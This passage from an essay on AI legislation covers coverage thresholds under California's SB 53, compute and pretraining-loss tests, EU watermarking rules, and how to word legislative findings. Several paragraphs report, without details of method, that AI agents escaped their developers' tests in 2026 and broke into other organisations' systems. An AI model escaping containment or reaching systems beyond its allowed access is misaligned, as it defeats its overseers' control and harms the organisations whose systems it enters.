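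They may have had good reasons. An official who can lower a threshold can usually raise it, and an attorney general hostile to the law could have raised this one until no model qualified. As a compromise, the law could let the department lower the threshold by regulation but leave any increase to the legislature. Legislators could also let a recommendation take effect after, say, 90 days unless they vote against it.

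The deadline for public comments on the first review fell before both the attack on Hugging Face and the publication of Kaplan's figures. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the department would consider only comments submitted before 1 June 2026. The attack came the next month, and Kaplan published his figures four weeks before the report was due. The department's staff must still assess recent evidence, so they can take both into account if they have time.

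Lawmakers also have to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover a model, and whether outsiders can check. If coverage depends on the amount of computation used in training, developers can tell, because they plan that amount in advance. Outsiders have a harder time checking. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Anthropic's models have usually been too high, so outsiders could easily have assumed that the law covered models it did not.

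One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it in setting common limits on development. Kaplan finds it valuable for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and companies rarely publish it. A legal definition could instead combine measures, for example by covering any model above the threshold and any other that performs as well on agreed tests. That would be more complicated, and somebody would have to keep the tests up to date.

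### A threat that never arrived?

Critics say part of the EU's AI Act has aged differently. The Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that others can identify it. In August 2026 Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt, a technology blog, that the EU had aimed these rules at a threat that "never really materialized", the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to fool the public. Anthropic had just begun to watermark Claude's text by slightly favouring certain words, which leaves a pattern that a suitable detector can recognise. Masnick feared that people would use such detectors to accuse writers of cheating even if the writers had used AI only to edit.

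His complaint is strongest for text. A rule meant to expose fake videos does little good if it mainly identifies people who asked Claude to tidy a paragraph. But the EU's code of practice exempts text that a model merely corrected or translated, so Anthropic's decision to watermark everything is part of the problem. People have also done serious harm with deepfakes by making sexual images of others without their consent, although a label would give the victims little comfort.

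AI could already produce convincing fakes when the EU passed the Act, so the rules were justified by an existing ability. If Masnick is correct, legislators still misjudged how people would use it. A legislature could make the same mistake with the 2026 break-ins if it built a law around escapes from tests and the worst harm came from somewhere else. So far, companies must still comply with the EU's rules despite the complaint.

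### Writing findings for 2030

Legislators can make a law less dependent on any single claim by giving several reasons for it, as Congress did when it justified Title X by women's access to contraception as well as population growth. Suppose each reason has a 60% chance of still being convincing in 2030. A law with three independent reasons would have a 94% chance of keeping at least one:

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

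The reasons for a law are seldom independent. For example, a law might have three, with a 20% chance that the public stops worrying about AI altogether and all three fail. If each reason otherwise has a 75% chance of surviving, its overall chance is 60%. The chance that at least one survives is then 79%, compared with 94% if the three were independent. Supporters would gain more from different kinds of reasons, such as catastrophic risk and customers' need for accurate information about AI products, than from three versions of the same fear.

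A legislature could also replace a date with a range of probabilities. For example, the law could state that "in 2026, informed estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 ranged from below 10% to above 50%." That would remain true whether or not AGI arrived by then. Opponents could still mock the higher estimates, but they could not say that the legislature had endorsed them. Legislators may find such a statement harder to vote for, because voters would learn from it that the experts disagree.

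Imagine a state that wants to explain in 2026 why developers must publish safety plans. It could write its finding in any of these ways:

- Dated forecast: "Artificial general intelligence is likely to exist by the end of 2027, and the public needs protection before then."
- Recent incident: "In 2026, AI agents escaped from their developers' tests and broke into the computer systems of other organisations."
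- Combined: "In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Experts disagree about when AI could do much greater harm, but many see a substantial chance within ten years, and the state needs several years to prepare."

The table compares how each would read in 2030.

| Finding | No AGI, but more break-ins | No AGI and no more break-ins | AGI arrived in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
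| Dated forecast | Wrong, and silent about the harm that did occur | Wrong, with no other reason given | Wrong about the year, right about the need to prepare |
| Recent incident | True, with newer cases to support it | True, but companies say they have fixed the problem | True, but silent about the larger danger |
| Combined | True on both points | True, but supporters must rely on the forecast | True, and easy to defend |

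The combined finding does best in every column, but it has two drawbacks. "Substantial chance" is vague, and critics could fairly complain that an uneventful decade would not disprove it. A longer finding also gives a company's lawyers more claims to dispute if a judge examines the facts behind the law. The recent-incident version is the easiest to prove and might be enough for a legislature that wanted only disclosure, but it would leave out the main reason to cap self-improving AI.

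If SB 53's yearly incident reports prove informative, they could provide evidence from after 2026, which none of the three wordings can do, without anyone having to amend the law's findings.
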